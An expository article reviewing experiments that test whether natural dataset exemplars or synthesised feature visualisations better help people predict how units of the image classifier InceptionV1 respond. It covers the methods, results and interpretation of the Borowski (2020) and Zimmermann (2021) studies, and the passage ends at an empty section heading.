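# Dataset examples versus synthesised inputs as aids for people inspecting neural network features

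## Two ways to show a person what a network has learned

A neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs develops its own internal measurements of an image, and nobody writes down what they stand for. To learn what one part of the network responds to, interpretability researchers can collect real photographs that make it respond strongly, or run an optimisation procedure that constructs an artificial image with the same effect. A person then looks at the pictures and judges what the part does. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments to measure how often that judgement is right and whether real or artificial pictures help people more.

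Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers, each made up of many channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position of its input and outputs a grid of numbers, one per position. A *unit* is the part of the network being inspected. In most of the studies, it is one channel with its numbers averaged over the whole image. The unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image, and its *feature* is the image pattern that the unit responds to.

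*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a unit that responds to dogs. Its feature could be just the dog's eye or the whole face. Both hypotheses lead to the same prediction for most photographs of dogs, but not for a close-up of a single eye or a sheepdog whose fringe covers its eyes. Someone who has settled on the wrong hypothesis will predict the wrong activation for those images.

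### Natural exemplars

The simpler method needs only a dataset. A researcher runs every image through the network and ranks the images by the unit's activation. The top-ranked images are the unit's *natural exemplars*, and images from the bottom can serve as a contrast. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) took their exemplars from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Zimmermann and colleagues searched only about half of the much larger training set to save computation.

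For the dog unit, the nine highest-ranked photographs might all show a dog looking at the camera. That is informative, but it doesn't settle whether the unit responds to the eye or the face, because every photograph contains both. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) had already described this weakness. The researcher has to decide how many images to keep and then work out what they have in common. Only part of each image may cause the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

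### Feature visualisations

Erhan and colleagues saw no need to restrict the search to images that already exist. They treated the question as an optimisation problem over all possible inputs and called the technique *activation maximisation*:

x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the norm were not fixed at some value ρ, the procedure could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

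The procedure starts from an image of random pixels. It computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeats these steps until the activation hardly increases. The result is a *feature visualisation*. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in training, which uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the images.

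Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximisation on small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran it from nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most runs led to roughly the same pattern, which suggested that a single picture could fairly characterise a unit. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the patterns no longer matched, and the researchers doubted that one could still find a simple picture for each unit as images grew larger. They preferred the results of activation maximisation to those of two other techniques, but conceded that they had no objective measure and were judging by eye.

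Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to networks trained on ImageNet. They maximised the score of an output class, and instead of fixing the norm they subtracted a penalty for large pixel values. Much of the later work fits the same template, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write in a general form. With a(x) for the activation, it reads:

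x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

The regulariser, R(x), increases as the image looks less like a real one. The constant λ sets the weight of R(x) relative to the activation. Simonyan and colleagues use the squared norm of the image as R(x).

### Why the image turns to noise, and four remedies

With λ at zero and no other constraint, the optimisation produces fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but that a person cannot interpret. This happens because nothing in a(x) favours photographs. The network accepts any grid of pixels, and most possible grids look nothing like a photograph.

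In *Feature Visualization*, an article that set the standard method for years, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace part of the effect to the network's design. Many layers shrink their input by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, and a checkerboard pattern builds up. They say they do not fully understand the phenomenon, but they suspect a close link to adversarial examples, inputs with small, often invisible alterations that cause a network to misclassify them.

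An *image prior* is any constraint or learned model used to make a feature visualisation look more like a real image. Researchers have used four main kinds, often in combination.

Penalties are the oldest kind of regulariser. Total variation, for instance, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckle raises the penalty R(x) a lot and smooth areas barely raise it. Blurring the image at every step has much the same effect. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) compared several regularisers from earlier papers, including these two. Both suppress sharp edges along with the noise, which is a drawback because the unit may respond to an edge.

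A second remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The optimisation then looks for an image x with a high average a(τ(x)), where τ is a random transformation. This discourages speckle, which tends to depend on the exact alignment of pixels and lose its effect after a small shift, but preserves features such as eyes, which remain recognisable when moved by two pixels.

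The Fourier parameterisation changes what the optimisation adjusts. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. Instead of pixel values, the procedure adjusts the coefficients z of these waves and computes the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and the weights w boost the low frequencies, so a step of a given size changes broad shapes more than fine texture. This parameterisation can still produce any image in principle, and Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. It reduced the speckle even when they switched off all other constraints. Their full recipe combined it with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels,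 rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

The strongest prior is a learned generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimisation searches over these lists instead of pixels, so every candidate resembles a photograph. This gives the most lifelike results, but it is unclear whether any given detail comes from the inspected network or the generator. Fel and colleagues reject generators for this reason and instead hold one part of the image's frequency content at its average across real photographs.

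Olah and colleagues arrange all these methods on a single scale, from unconstrained optimisation, through increasingly strong priors, to dataset examples. Dataset examples are at the far end because searching a dataset amounts to using a prior so strong that it allows only existing images.

### The argument from causes and correlates

Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that synthesising images is useful even when a dataset already contains images that activate a unit strongly, because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". In photographs, eyes come with faces, so a unit for eyes and a unit for whole faces could have nearly the same dataset examples. Optimisation starts from noise and adds only what raises the activation. If the muzzle and ears contribute nothing to the activation, the finished image should show only eyes.

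"Feature Visualization" illustrates the ambiguity of dataset examples with four units of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It shows dataset examples beside synthesised images for each unit. One caption reads "Baseball—or stripes?", and the others raise the same question about animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. The paper also values synthesis for its flexibility. A researcher can optimise an image for two units at once to see how they interact, while a fixed dataset may contain no image that shows this.

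The causal argument for synthesised inputs works best when the prior is weak. A prior based on real photographs reflects the fact that eyes come with faces, so it may add the rest of the face whether or not the unit responds to it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. Strong regularisation gives more realistic pictures but risks misleading correlations, while weak regularisation avoids those correlations but gives pictures that have less to do with how the network behaves in use. The causal argument is therefore weakest for the pictures that people find easiest to read.

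Olah and colleagues did not present synthesis as a replacement for real images. A dataset offers variety and examples at every level of activation, while optimisation usually yields one extreme picture. In one case, a single feature visualisation showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then added a term to the objective that pushed several images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to the texture of fur. Natural exemplars broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Researchers still combine synthetic and natural images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants one synthetic image and nine natural exemplars of each feature.

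### Doubts about the synthetic images

Feature visualisations quickly became popular and soon drew complaints, several of which Borowski and colleagues collected. In one of these, from 2015, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte asked how well the appealing pictures in publications represent a network's units in general. Olah and colleagues published visualisations of every channel in GoogLeNet as an appendix, so readers could look beyond the selected examples. Inspecting them provides only limited evidence, however, because a picture can be easy to interpret and still suggest the wrong feature.

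A more basic worry is that the speckle the priors remove does activate the unit, often very strongly. Adversarial examples suggest that the network may rely partly on patterns people cannot perceive. If it does, a prior that makes the picture legible also hides some of what the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues could reply that such patterns do not occur in real photographs, so they matter little for behaviour in ordinary use. That reply is reasonable, but it concedes something, because it makes natural images the standard for judging an explanation.

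The third complaint is that feature visualisations show only what activates a unit most strongly. Borowski and colleagues mention features that produce, for instance, 70% of a unit's maximal activation but never appear in an image optimised for the maximum. Zimmermann and colleagues note that, mathematically, knowing where a function has its maximum is generally not enough to describe the function. Natural exemplars have the same limitation when a researcher looks only at the top of the ranking, but with a dataset the researcher can easily look further down.

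### Units with more than one feature

The dog example assumes that the unit has one feature and that the only difficulty is identifying it. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units and so must spread them across shared units. For a polysemantic unit, a single picture of either kind can be accurate and still omit most of what the unit responds to.

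Researchers now often deal with this by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An encoder computes the features, and a decoder uses them to approximate the original activations. Training reduces the error in this approximation while keeping few features active. Colin and colleagues, for example, used ten times as many features as the layer had dimensions and let 38 be active at once. Each feature has an activation for every input, so a researcher can find natural exemplars for it, or synthesise an image, just as for a unit. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on this as inconclusive so far. In the paper's tests on image networks,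 the standard measures of how interpretable such features are did not correlate with one another.

### Measuring understanding by prediction

None of these arguments shows which kind of picture helps people more. To find out, researchers have to define what it means to understand a unit and then test people on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed several tests, of which *forward simulation* is the most relevant here. A person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the explanation has conveyed how the model behaves, the predictions should be good. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, the person says how the input would need to change to change the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, observed that researchers had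 implemented forward simulation in many different ways and badly needed to agree on a procedure.

Borowski and colleagues made the first measured comparison of feature visualisations with natural exemplars, applying forward simulation to single units inside a network. The explanation is a set of *reference images* that show the participant what the unit responds to. These are natural exemplars in one condition and feature visualisations in another. The participant then sees two *query images*, photographs that are not among the references, and has to pick the one that activates the unit more strongly.

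This is a *two-alternative forced choice*, a task with two options of which the participant must choose one. It spares people from estimating an activation as a number, which would mean little to most of them, and it provides a fixed point for comparison, since pure guessing gives 50% correct. A further condition without any reference images shows how far people get from the query images alone. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar phrase "binary forced choice" for a different test, in which people pick the better of two explanations.)

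How much a correct answer reveals depends on the query images. Suppose one participant concludes from the reference images that the dog unit responds to eyes, and another concludes that it responds to whole faces. If the query images show a dog's face and a suspension bridge, both participants will correctly choose the dog. Distinguishing between the two hypotheses would require a pair such as a face with its eyes covered and the same face with its muzzle covered. Borowski and colleagues took their query images from opposite extremes of the activation ranking to give participants the best possible chance of success.

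## The first direct comparison: predicting which image activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues released their study in October 2020 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in May 2021. They had included natural exemplars only as a baseline that they expected feature visualisations to beat, but people did better with the exemplars. Several later experiments reuse or modify the task. Colin and colleagues credit the study with pioneering the evaluation of interpretability through psychophysics, which measures how people's judgements depend on what they perceive.

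### A single trial

The network was InceptionV1, with the same trained weights that Olah and colleagues had used. The synthetic images came from their code and settings, so the experiment tested the method as they had released it.

Each trial concerns one unit. Nine reference images on the right of the screen activate the unit very strongly, and nine on the left activate it very weakly. In the natural condition, all 18 are photographs from the two ends of the activation ranking. In the synthetic condition, the images on the right are optimised to maximise the unit's activation and those on the left to minimise it. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the network sets negative values to zero, so the images on the left can push the activation below zero. They also added Olah and colleagues' diversity term so that the nine images on each side differ from one another.

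The two query images, one from each end of the ranking, appear in the middle of the screen. They are photographs in every condition. The participant chooses an image by clicking a 1, 2 or 3 next to it, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" or "very confident". There is no time limit, but the computer records how long the answer takes. A green frame then marks the correct image.

The task requires no technical knowledge. The experimenter told lay participants that the strongly activating images were the favourites of a computer program, and asked which query image would be another favourite. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues ask more simply which image in the middle is more similar to those on the right.

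The task was at its easiest for one unit in the eighth of the network's nine main modules. All ten people who judged this unit in the first experiment chose correctly, whether they saw natural or synthetic references. Its feature visualisations contain fairly clear bird-like shapes, and Zimmermann and colleagues later used the unit to explain a task of their own to participants.

### Two laboratory experiments

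Experiment I compared natural references, synthetic references and no references, with ten participants who were all familiar with convolutional networks. Borowski and colleagues tested 45 units from across InceptionV1, which has nine modules, each with four parallel branches. Three branches apply filters of different sizes, and the fourth pools neighbouring values. The researchers picked one unit at random from every branch of every module, which gave 36, and added nine that looked easy to interpret.

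Each participant judged every unit once in each of the three conditions, with new query images each time, for a total of 135 main trials. Blocks with natural and synthetic references alternated, and half of the participants started with each kind. The trials without references came at the beginning and the end.

Experiment II had 10 expert and 13 lay participants and covered 80 units. It dropped the condition without references and varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included weakly activating ones.

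In both experiments, participants sat in a darkened room with a chinrest 60 cm from the screen. Occasional catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image, were included to test whether participants were paying attention. They missed 2 of 180 catch trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II, so inattention can explain few of the errors in the main trials.

After both experiments, Borowski and colleagues noticed that their code had taken the strongly activating photographs from the top 110 of the 50,000 in the validation set, instead of spreading them over the top 200 as intended. The correct query image always ranked between 91st and 110th, and the incorrect one came from the bottom 20, as planned. The mistake hardly affects the comparison, because the query images came from the same ranks whichever references the participant saw, and a photograph ranked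 110th out of 50,000 is still an extreme one.

### The main result

Participants in Experiment I chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural references, in 82 ± 4% with synthetic references, and in close to the 50% expected from guessing without references. The margins are two standard errors of the average across participants.

The last figure shows that the query images alone do not give away the answer, as they might if strongly activating photographs were generally more striking. It also shows that the synthetic images helped, since they raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points over having no references. This benefit is easy to overlook because the study's title states that natural images do better.

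Participants also answered faster with natural references, by about 3.7 seconds on average when they were right. This rules out the possibility that they were more accurate because they took more care over the photographs. They were also very confident in their correct answers much more often with natural references. This difference in confidence is statistically significant (p < .001), but the test treats every answer as independent even though only ten people gave them.

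Participants were wrong more than twice as often with synthetic references (18% of trials) as with natural ones (8%). When accuracy is this high, a gap of ten percentage points is a large relative difference in errors.

Psychophysics has a measure, d′ ("d prime"), that corrects for this compression. Suppose that each query image gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the references, and that these impressions vary randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The quantity d′ is the distance between the average impression of the correct image and that of the incorrect one. A participant who picks the image with the stronger impression will be wrong whenever chance variation reverses the order. The difference between two independent impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion of correct answers, p, is:

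p = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For natural references, Φ⁻¹(0.92) is about 1.41, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. For synthetic references, Φ⁻¹(0.82) is about 0.92, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. On this scale, people were roughly two thirds as sensitive with synthetic references as with natural ones. Borowski and colleagues report only percentages, so this conversion is not theirs. It is also rough, because it uses averages over people and units that varied a good deal and assumes that participants had no preference for one position on the screen.

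### Which units

Natural references worked better than synthesised ones in most layers and in all four kinds of branch. The first and last modules seemed slightly harder than the rest with either kind of reference.

Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic references to work better in the early layers, where units respond to simple patterns such as stripes and colours, but they did not. For example, one unit in the first module appears to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Its natural exemplars show this clearly, while the lines in its feature visualisations seem to run in random directions. The researchers suspect that the diversity term and their use of the same optimisation settings for every layer are partly responsible. If so, some of the deficit comes from the settings rather than from synthesis itself.

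Results varied between individual units. For a unit in the sixth module, nine of the ten participants were right with natural references and only four with synthetic ones. For a unit in the last module, the scores were reversed. Ten answers are too few to say much about a single unit, since someone who guesses will get four or fewer right more than a third of the time. Still, the second result suggests that the average advantage of photographs may not hold for every unit.

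The researchers looked through the images and found that easy units tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes. Hard units often had very varied reference images or features that matched no familiar concept. In other cases the answer depended on a small detail, or the reference images supported either choice. One unit had eyes in both its strongly and weakly activating synthetic images, and the correct query image was a frog, which a participant could have found similar to either group. Eight of the ten participants still chose correctly with synthetic references. The researchers said they were often surprised that people had found the correct image and could not explain how.

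The results for the nine hand-picked units are relevant to Kriegeskorte's question of whether published feature visualisations are representative. Borowski and colleagues took seven of these units from those that Olah and colleagues had singled out as interpretable, and chose the other two themselves. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones. The difference was not significant for natural references (p = .59) or synthetic references (p = .18) separately, but it was for the two combined (p = .035). Selecting units that look interpretable may therefore have a small benefit, but it is far too small to suggest that feature visualisations help only with showcase examples. Participants also did better with natural references than with synthetic ones on the hand-picked units too.

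### Experts and lay people

In Experiment II, neural network experts and lay people performed about equally well, with no detectable difference (p = .44). Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better. Both groups did better with natural references than with synthetic ones.

They also split the experts by how much they knew about feature visualisation. With synthetic references, the more knowledgeable experts were less accurate in Experiment I and more accurate in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups consisted of a single person, so the trends are probably noise. A study of 23 people could also miss a modest effect of expertise. Still, the lack of a consistent effect encouraged the same research group to move later experiments online, where participants are cheaper and far more numerous.

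### How many references, and which

When papers present feature visualisations, some show one image per unit, others show several, and a few add images that activate the unit weakly. Experiment II compared four arrangements: one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

Participants were more accurate when they saw more images and when weakly activating images were included, though not all of these gains were significant. They did better with natural references than with synthetic ones in all four arrangements. With a single strongly activating image, they were right in 73 ± 4% of trials for natural images and 64 ± 5% for synthetic ones (the abstract gives 65%). With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, the scores were 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. The extra images therefore added 18 percentage points in the natural condition but only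 8 in the synthetic one.

The natural references probably gained more from the extra images because photographs vary in many irrelevant ways. One photograph of a dog on a lawn leaves open whether the unit responds to the dog, the grass or the collar, and eight more photographs rule out most of these possibilities. The nine synthetic images for a unit all come from the same procedure, so they may also share its artefacts.

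When shown a single image, participants did better with a photograph than with a feature visualisation. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that feature visualisations separate causes from correlates. If a visualisation contains only what raises the activation, its advantage should be greatest over a single photograph, which contains many things that don't affect the activation.

Both experiments used the same arrangement with nine images of each type, but accuracy with synthetic references fell from 82% in Experiment I to 72% in Experiment II, while accuracy with natural references barely changed. Either of two differences between the experiments could have contributed to the drop. Three quarters of the units in Experiment II were new, and participants had 20 trials in each condition instead of 45, so they had less opportunity to learn from the feedback.

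Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 260 participants and gave each only one kind of reference. In Experiment I, everybody had seen the same units with both kinds and could have applied what they learned from one to the other. The repeat used only units from the branch with 3 × 3 filters, and the researchers chose the number of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Participants were right in 84 ± 3% of trials with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones.

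| Experiment | Correct with natural references | Correct with synthetic references | d′, natural | d′, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine strong and nine weak images | 92% | 82% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Experiment II, nine strong and nine weak images | 91% | 72% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Experiment II, one strong image | 73% | 64% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Online replication | 84% | 65% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The d′ values come from the same conversion as before. The difference has the same direction in every row but varies in size, and feature visualisations do best in the familiar pair of 92% and 82%. Practice may be one reason for the variation. The online participants answered only nine main trials after two practice trials, and they did about as badly with a full set of synthetic references as the laboratory participants did with a single image.

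### What participants made of the images

Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitive the synthetic images were. Participants saw feature visualisations of a unit alongside photographs that activated it strongly, and moved a slider between −100 and +100 to rate how well the visualisations explained the photographs. Olah and colleagues had selected all three units as interpretable, so the ratings should have been favourable. Instead they averaged near zero, with large differences between people. When participants in Experiment II rated the images again at the end, the ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three units, and only slightly.

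The interviews were consistent with these results. Participants found some feature visualisations intuitive but could not match others to any concept they could name, and a few found them exhausting to interpret. Four said that their gut feeling about the synthetic images was more reliable, which might explain how people could use images they did not find especially clear. Participants had looked for colours, edges, repeated patterns, line orientation and small objects, and most had changed their strategy during the task. Lay participants in particular said that the feedback had taught them new strategies.

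A few people in Experiment I said they instead looked for the query image that resembled the weakly activating references and chose the other one. The researchers therefore varied the weakly activating images in Experiment II. This strategy also suggests a possible problem with the task, because a person can answer correctly by elimination without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues tested this possibility in 2026.

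### Do natural references have an unfair advantage?

The obvious objection to the study is that the natural references and the correct query image were both photographs from the top of the same ranking, so they are likely to share much more than the unit's feature. Suppose a unit responds to ripples on water, but most of its natural exemplars show boats, and so does the correct query image. A participant who thinks the unit responds to boats will get the trial right. If the feature visualisations show only ripples, a participant who sees them has to find ripples in a photograph dominated by a boat. In this example, participants would score higher with the photographs even though the synthetic images explain the unit better.

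The objection is harder to dismiss because the project page describes the task as judging which query image is more similar to the references. Photographs resemble other photographs in colour, composition and texture, regardless of what activates the unit.

The feature visualisations also nearly always activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did, a level the query images never approach. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the natural exemplars. The resulting images looked no more natural, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable. Matching activations this way would therefore have made the synthetic condition harder.

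Borowski and colleagues raised the objection about natural query images themselves and gave two answers. First, explanations of neural networks are mainly meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. Second, the causal argument for feature visualisation implies that synthetic images convey more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If they did, people should have been able to use that information to predict how the unit responds to photographs, but they predicted less well with synthetic images than with natural exemplars.

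The first answer is convincing for someone who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit. If boats and ripples appear together in the dataset, they will usually appear together in the next photograph too, so the prediction will usually be the same whichever one the person has noticed. This advantage is fair because it carries over to actual use. But the answer defends only the use of natural query images. The study's query images also came from the two ends of the activation ranking, and most photographs lie somewhere in between. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that people might find the synthetic images less helpful if the query images were less extreme. They planned to use pairs with more similar activations next.

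The second answer proves less than it seems to. A person might identify the right feature from a synthetic image and still fail to spot it in a cluttered photograph. The image would then be precise but hard to use. That is still a practical failure, because a visualisation has to work for the people who look at it, but it does not show that the image misrepresented the unit.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage of natural images comes from mere resemblance between the references and the query images. Zimmermann and colleagues partially checked this for a later experiment, which used 18 of the same units and also took its natural references and query images from the top of the ranking. They counted how often a query image had the same ImageNet label as the natural references and found little overlap, so people could not have succeeded just by matching ImageNet's categories. But those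 categories are narrow. ImageNet labels dog breeds separately, so photographs of ten different breeds would count as having no overlap even though anyone could see that they all show dogs.

Borowski and colleagues can still claim that natural exemplars are a better aid than synthesised images for predicting which of two very different photographs activates a unit of InceptionV1 more strongly. They can also recommend that researchers who have a dataset look at exemplars first, and ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to beat that baseline. They tested one method of feature visualisation on one network, and left open whether others would do better.

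Supporters of feature visualisation can still maintain that synthetic images are better at showing what causes a unit to respond. The experiment cannot refute this, because a participant who mistakes a correlate for the cause will predict just as well as long as the two occur together in the query images. But the experiment doesn't support the claim either, and supporters can no longer assume that isolating the cause makes a unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs easier to predict. In the summary of her dissertation, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, Borowski (2022) concluded that claims have to match the experiment. Testing a claim about causes requires query images in which one thing has been changed and the rest left alone. In response to similar comments from reviewers and audiences, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task in which people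 predict the effect of covering part of a photograph.

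## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If a unit responds to a dog's eyes, hiding the eyes should lower its activation much more than hiding the muzzle. Someone who knows what causes a response should therefore be able to predict how a change to the image will affect it. In an experiment presented at NeurIPS in 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues used this idea to test the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates causes from correlates. They ran it after comments on their earlier study from several people, including Chris Olah, that article's first author, prompted them to do so.

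The task is a simplified form of counterfactual simulation. Participants choose between two changes the researchers have already made to the image, rather than thinking of one themselves.

### Two copies of one photograph

Each trial uses one of the 20 photographs that activate the unit most strongly. The researchers cover a square of 90 × 90 pixels, fill it with the average colour of the pixels it hides, and compute the unit's activation. They repeat this for every possible position of the square and keep two copies of the photograph:

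p_high = arg max a(x_p) and p_low = arg min a(x_p), over all positions p

Here x_p is the photograph x with the patch at position p, and a(x_p) is the unit's activation for it. The activation is highest with the patch at p_high and lowest with it at p_low. The participant sees the uncovered photograph above two copies, one covered at p_high and the other at p_low, and has to pick the copy that activates the unit more strongly, which the instructions describe as the one a machine would favour.

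This design removes much of the help that overall resemblance could give people in the earlier task. For example, a participant who thinks that a unit for ripples responds to boats will choose the copy with the boat visible, and will be wrong if its patch hides the ripples.

Coloured squares do not occur in ordinary photographs, so the network might react to the patch itself. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph with and without the patch. The two sets of labels overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the patches rarely disrupted the final classification. This is weaker evidence about units in early layers, which could still respond to the edges of the square.

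The experiment used 18 of the units from the first laboratory study, one from the 3 × 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each InceptionV1 module.

### Five reference conditions

Participants saw one of five kinds of reference:

- Synthetic: nine feature visualisations, made with Olah and colleagues' method and its diversity term.
- Natural: nine natural exemplars.
- Mixed: five natural exemplars and four feature visualisations. Researchers often look at both together, and the combination might offer the precision of one and the readability of the other.
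- Blurred: the nine natural exemplars with everything blurred except one 90 × 90 square, placed where it keeps the activation as high as possible. This points participants to the part of each photograph that matters most.
- None: only the query images.

All the references activate the unit strongly. The weakly activating images that had helped people in the study by Borowski and colleagues are absent.

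Each participant took part in only one condition, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one kind of reference to another. This design also lets researchers add a new kind of reference without repeating the old conditions. Fel and colleagues later reused the task to test their own feature visualisations.

### Crowd workers and two experts

The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 323 participants, and the analysis covers the 250 who passed every check, 50 in each condition. They practised on blocks of four easy trials with feedback and had to continue until they got a whole block right. The group without references was exempt from this requirement because its practice trials had no obvious answer. Participants then did 18 main trials, one for each unit, mixed with three catch trials, all without feedback. Each unit had ten sets of images, and five people in each condition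 judged each set.

Zimmermann and colleagues set five exclusion criteria before collecting data. They excluded anyone who needed more than five attempts at the practice block, missed more than one catch trial, always chose the same side, spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions, or took less than 90 seconds or more than 15 minutes overall. The time limits were looser for the group without references, which had less to look at.

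These checks matter because the experiment found similar scores whatever participants saw, and careless participants would have produced the same result. The response times also suggest that people were trying, since they took roughly four to nine seconds per trial, and longer when they had references to study.

The study's two first authors then did every trial in every condition. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times, so their scores should be close to the best a person can do. They beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

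### Results, and rules that ignore the references

Participants were right in 67 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references (68% in the abstract), between 66% and 67% with natural, mixed and blurred references, and 60 ± 3% without references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

The feature visualisations helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Blurring the references to show people the relevant part of each exemplar did not raise their scores, which suggests that finding that part was not their main difficulty. They may instead have struggled to recognise the same feature in a new photograph, or some units may have features that people cannot identify even when they know where to look.

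In the earlier task, people without references performed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Here they did better, so the query images must give away part of the answer. To find out how, Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that ignore the references:

- Keep the main object visible. Three of the study's authors judged which copy did this, and their average score was 63 ± 1%.
- Cover the plainest region, meaning the one whose pixel values vary least. This also gave 63%.
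- Keep the centre of the photograph visible, since that is where objects tend to be.
- Keep visible the region that people are most likely to look at, according to DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where viewers direct their gaze.

The last two rules were less accurate than the first two. A rule that uses no information about the unit came within about four percentage points of the accuracy of people who had nine reference images.

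The main-object rule scored even higher, at 70 ± 2%, when the researchers took the majority vote of the three labellers instead of averaging their scores. This was more than the participants achieved in any condition, even though the labellers were often unsure and the researchers replaced unclear judgements with random guesses in 58 of the 180 trials. The researchers use the average because comparing a majority vote with participants who each judged alone is unfair. The majority-vote result still shows how often someone can answer correctly just by considering what the photograph is of.

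### Agreement between participants

Two people can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. To see whether participants chose alike, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of trials on which two people agree, and p_e is the proportion expected if they chose independently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Average values were at most 0.40, both between participants and between participants and the simple rules. If chance agreement is 50%, a value of 0.40 means agreeing on 70% of trials.

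People who saw unmodified photographs, alone or mixed with feature visualisations, made relatively similar choices. Those who saw only feature visualisations agreed less but were just as accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people pick up the same information from photographs because they are used to them, while synthetic images leave more room for interpretation.

Among the simple rules, the one based on gaze agreed most with participants' answers. Many participants may have relied on whatever stood out in the query photograph and only occasionally changed their minds because of the references.

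### Easy and difficult units

Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference. For most units, it was close to chance or slightly above it in all five conditions. A pooling unit in the eighth module was much easier, and seems to respond to a yellow and black pattern that is easy to spot in the references and the query photographs. For a pooling unit in the second module, people scored clearly below 50%, so something in the images must have led them to the wrong copy. Scores also varied widely between photographs for the same unit, although some of this is noise, with five people per set of images.

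Part of the variation comes from how much the position of the patch matters to the unit. The researchers measured this with the relative activation difference:

d = (a(x_high) − a(x_low)) / a(x)

Here x_high and x_low are the two covered copies and x is the uncovered photograph. People tended to be more accurate when d was large, and the trend was stronger for the pooling units than for those in the 3 × 3 branch. The value of d varied widely, even though the researchers had placed the patches to maximise it. One plausible reason is that some features, such as a texture, can fill the whole photograph, so the unit's activation falls by about the same amount wherever the patch goes. In such a trial, even someone who understands the unit perfectly has little basis for choosing between the two copies.

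### What the experiment refutes

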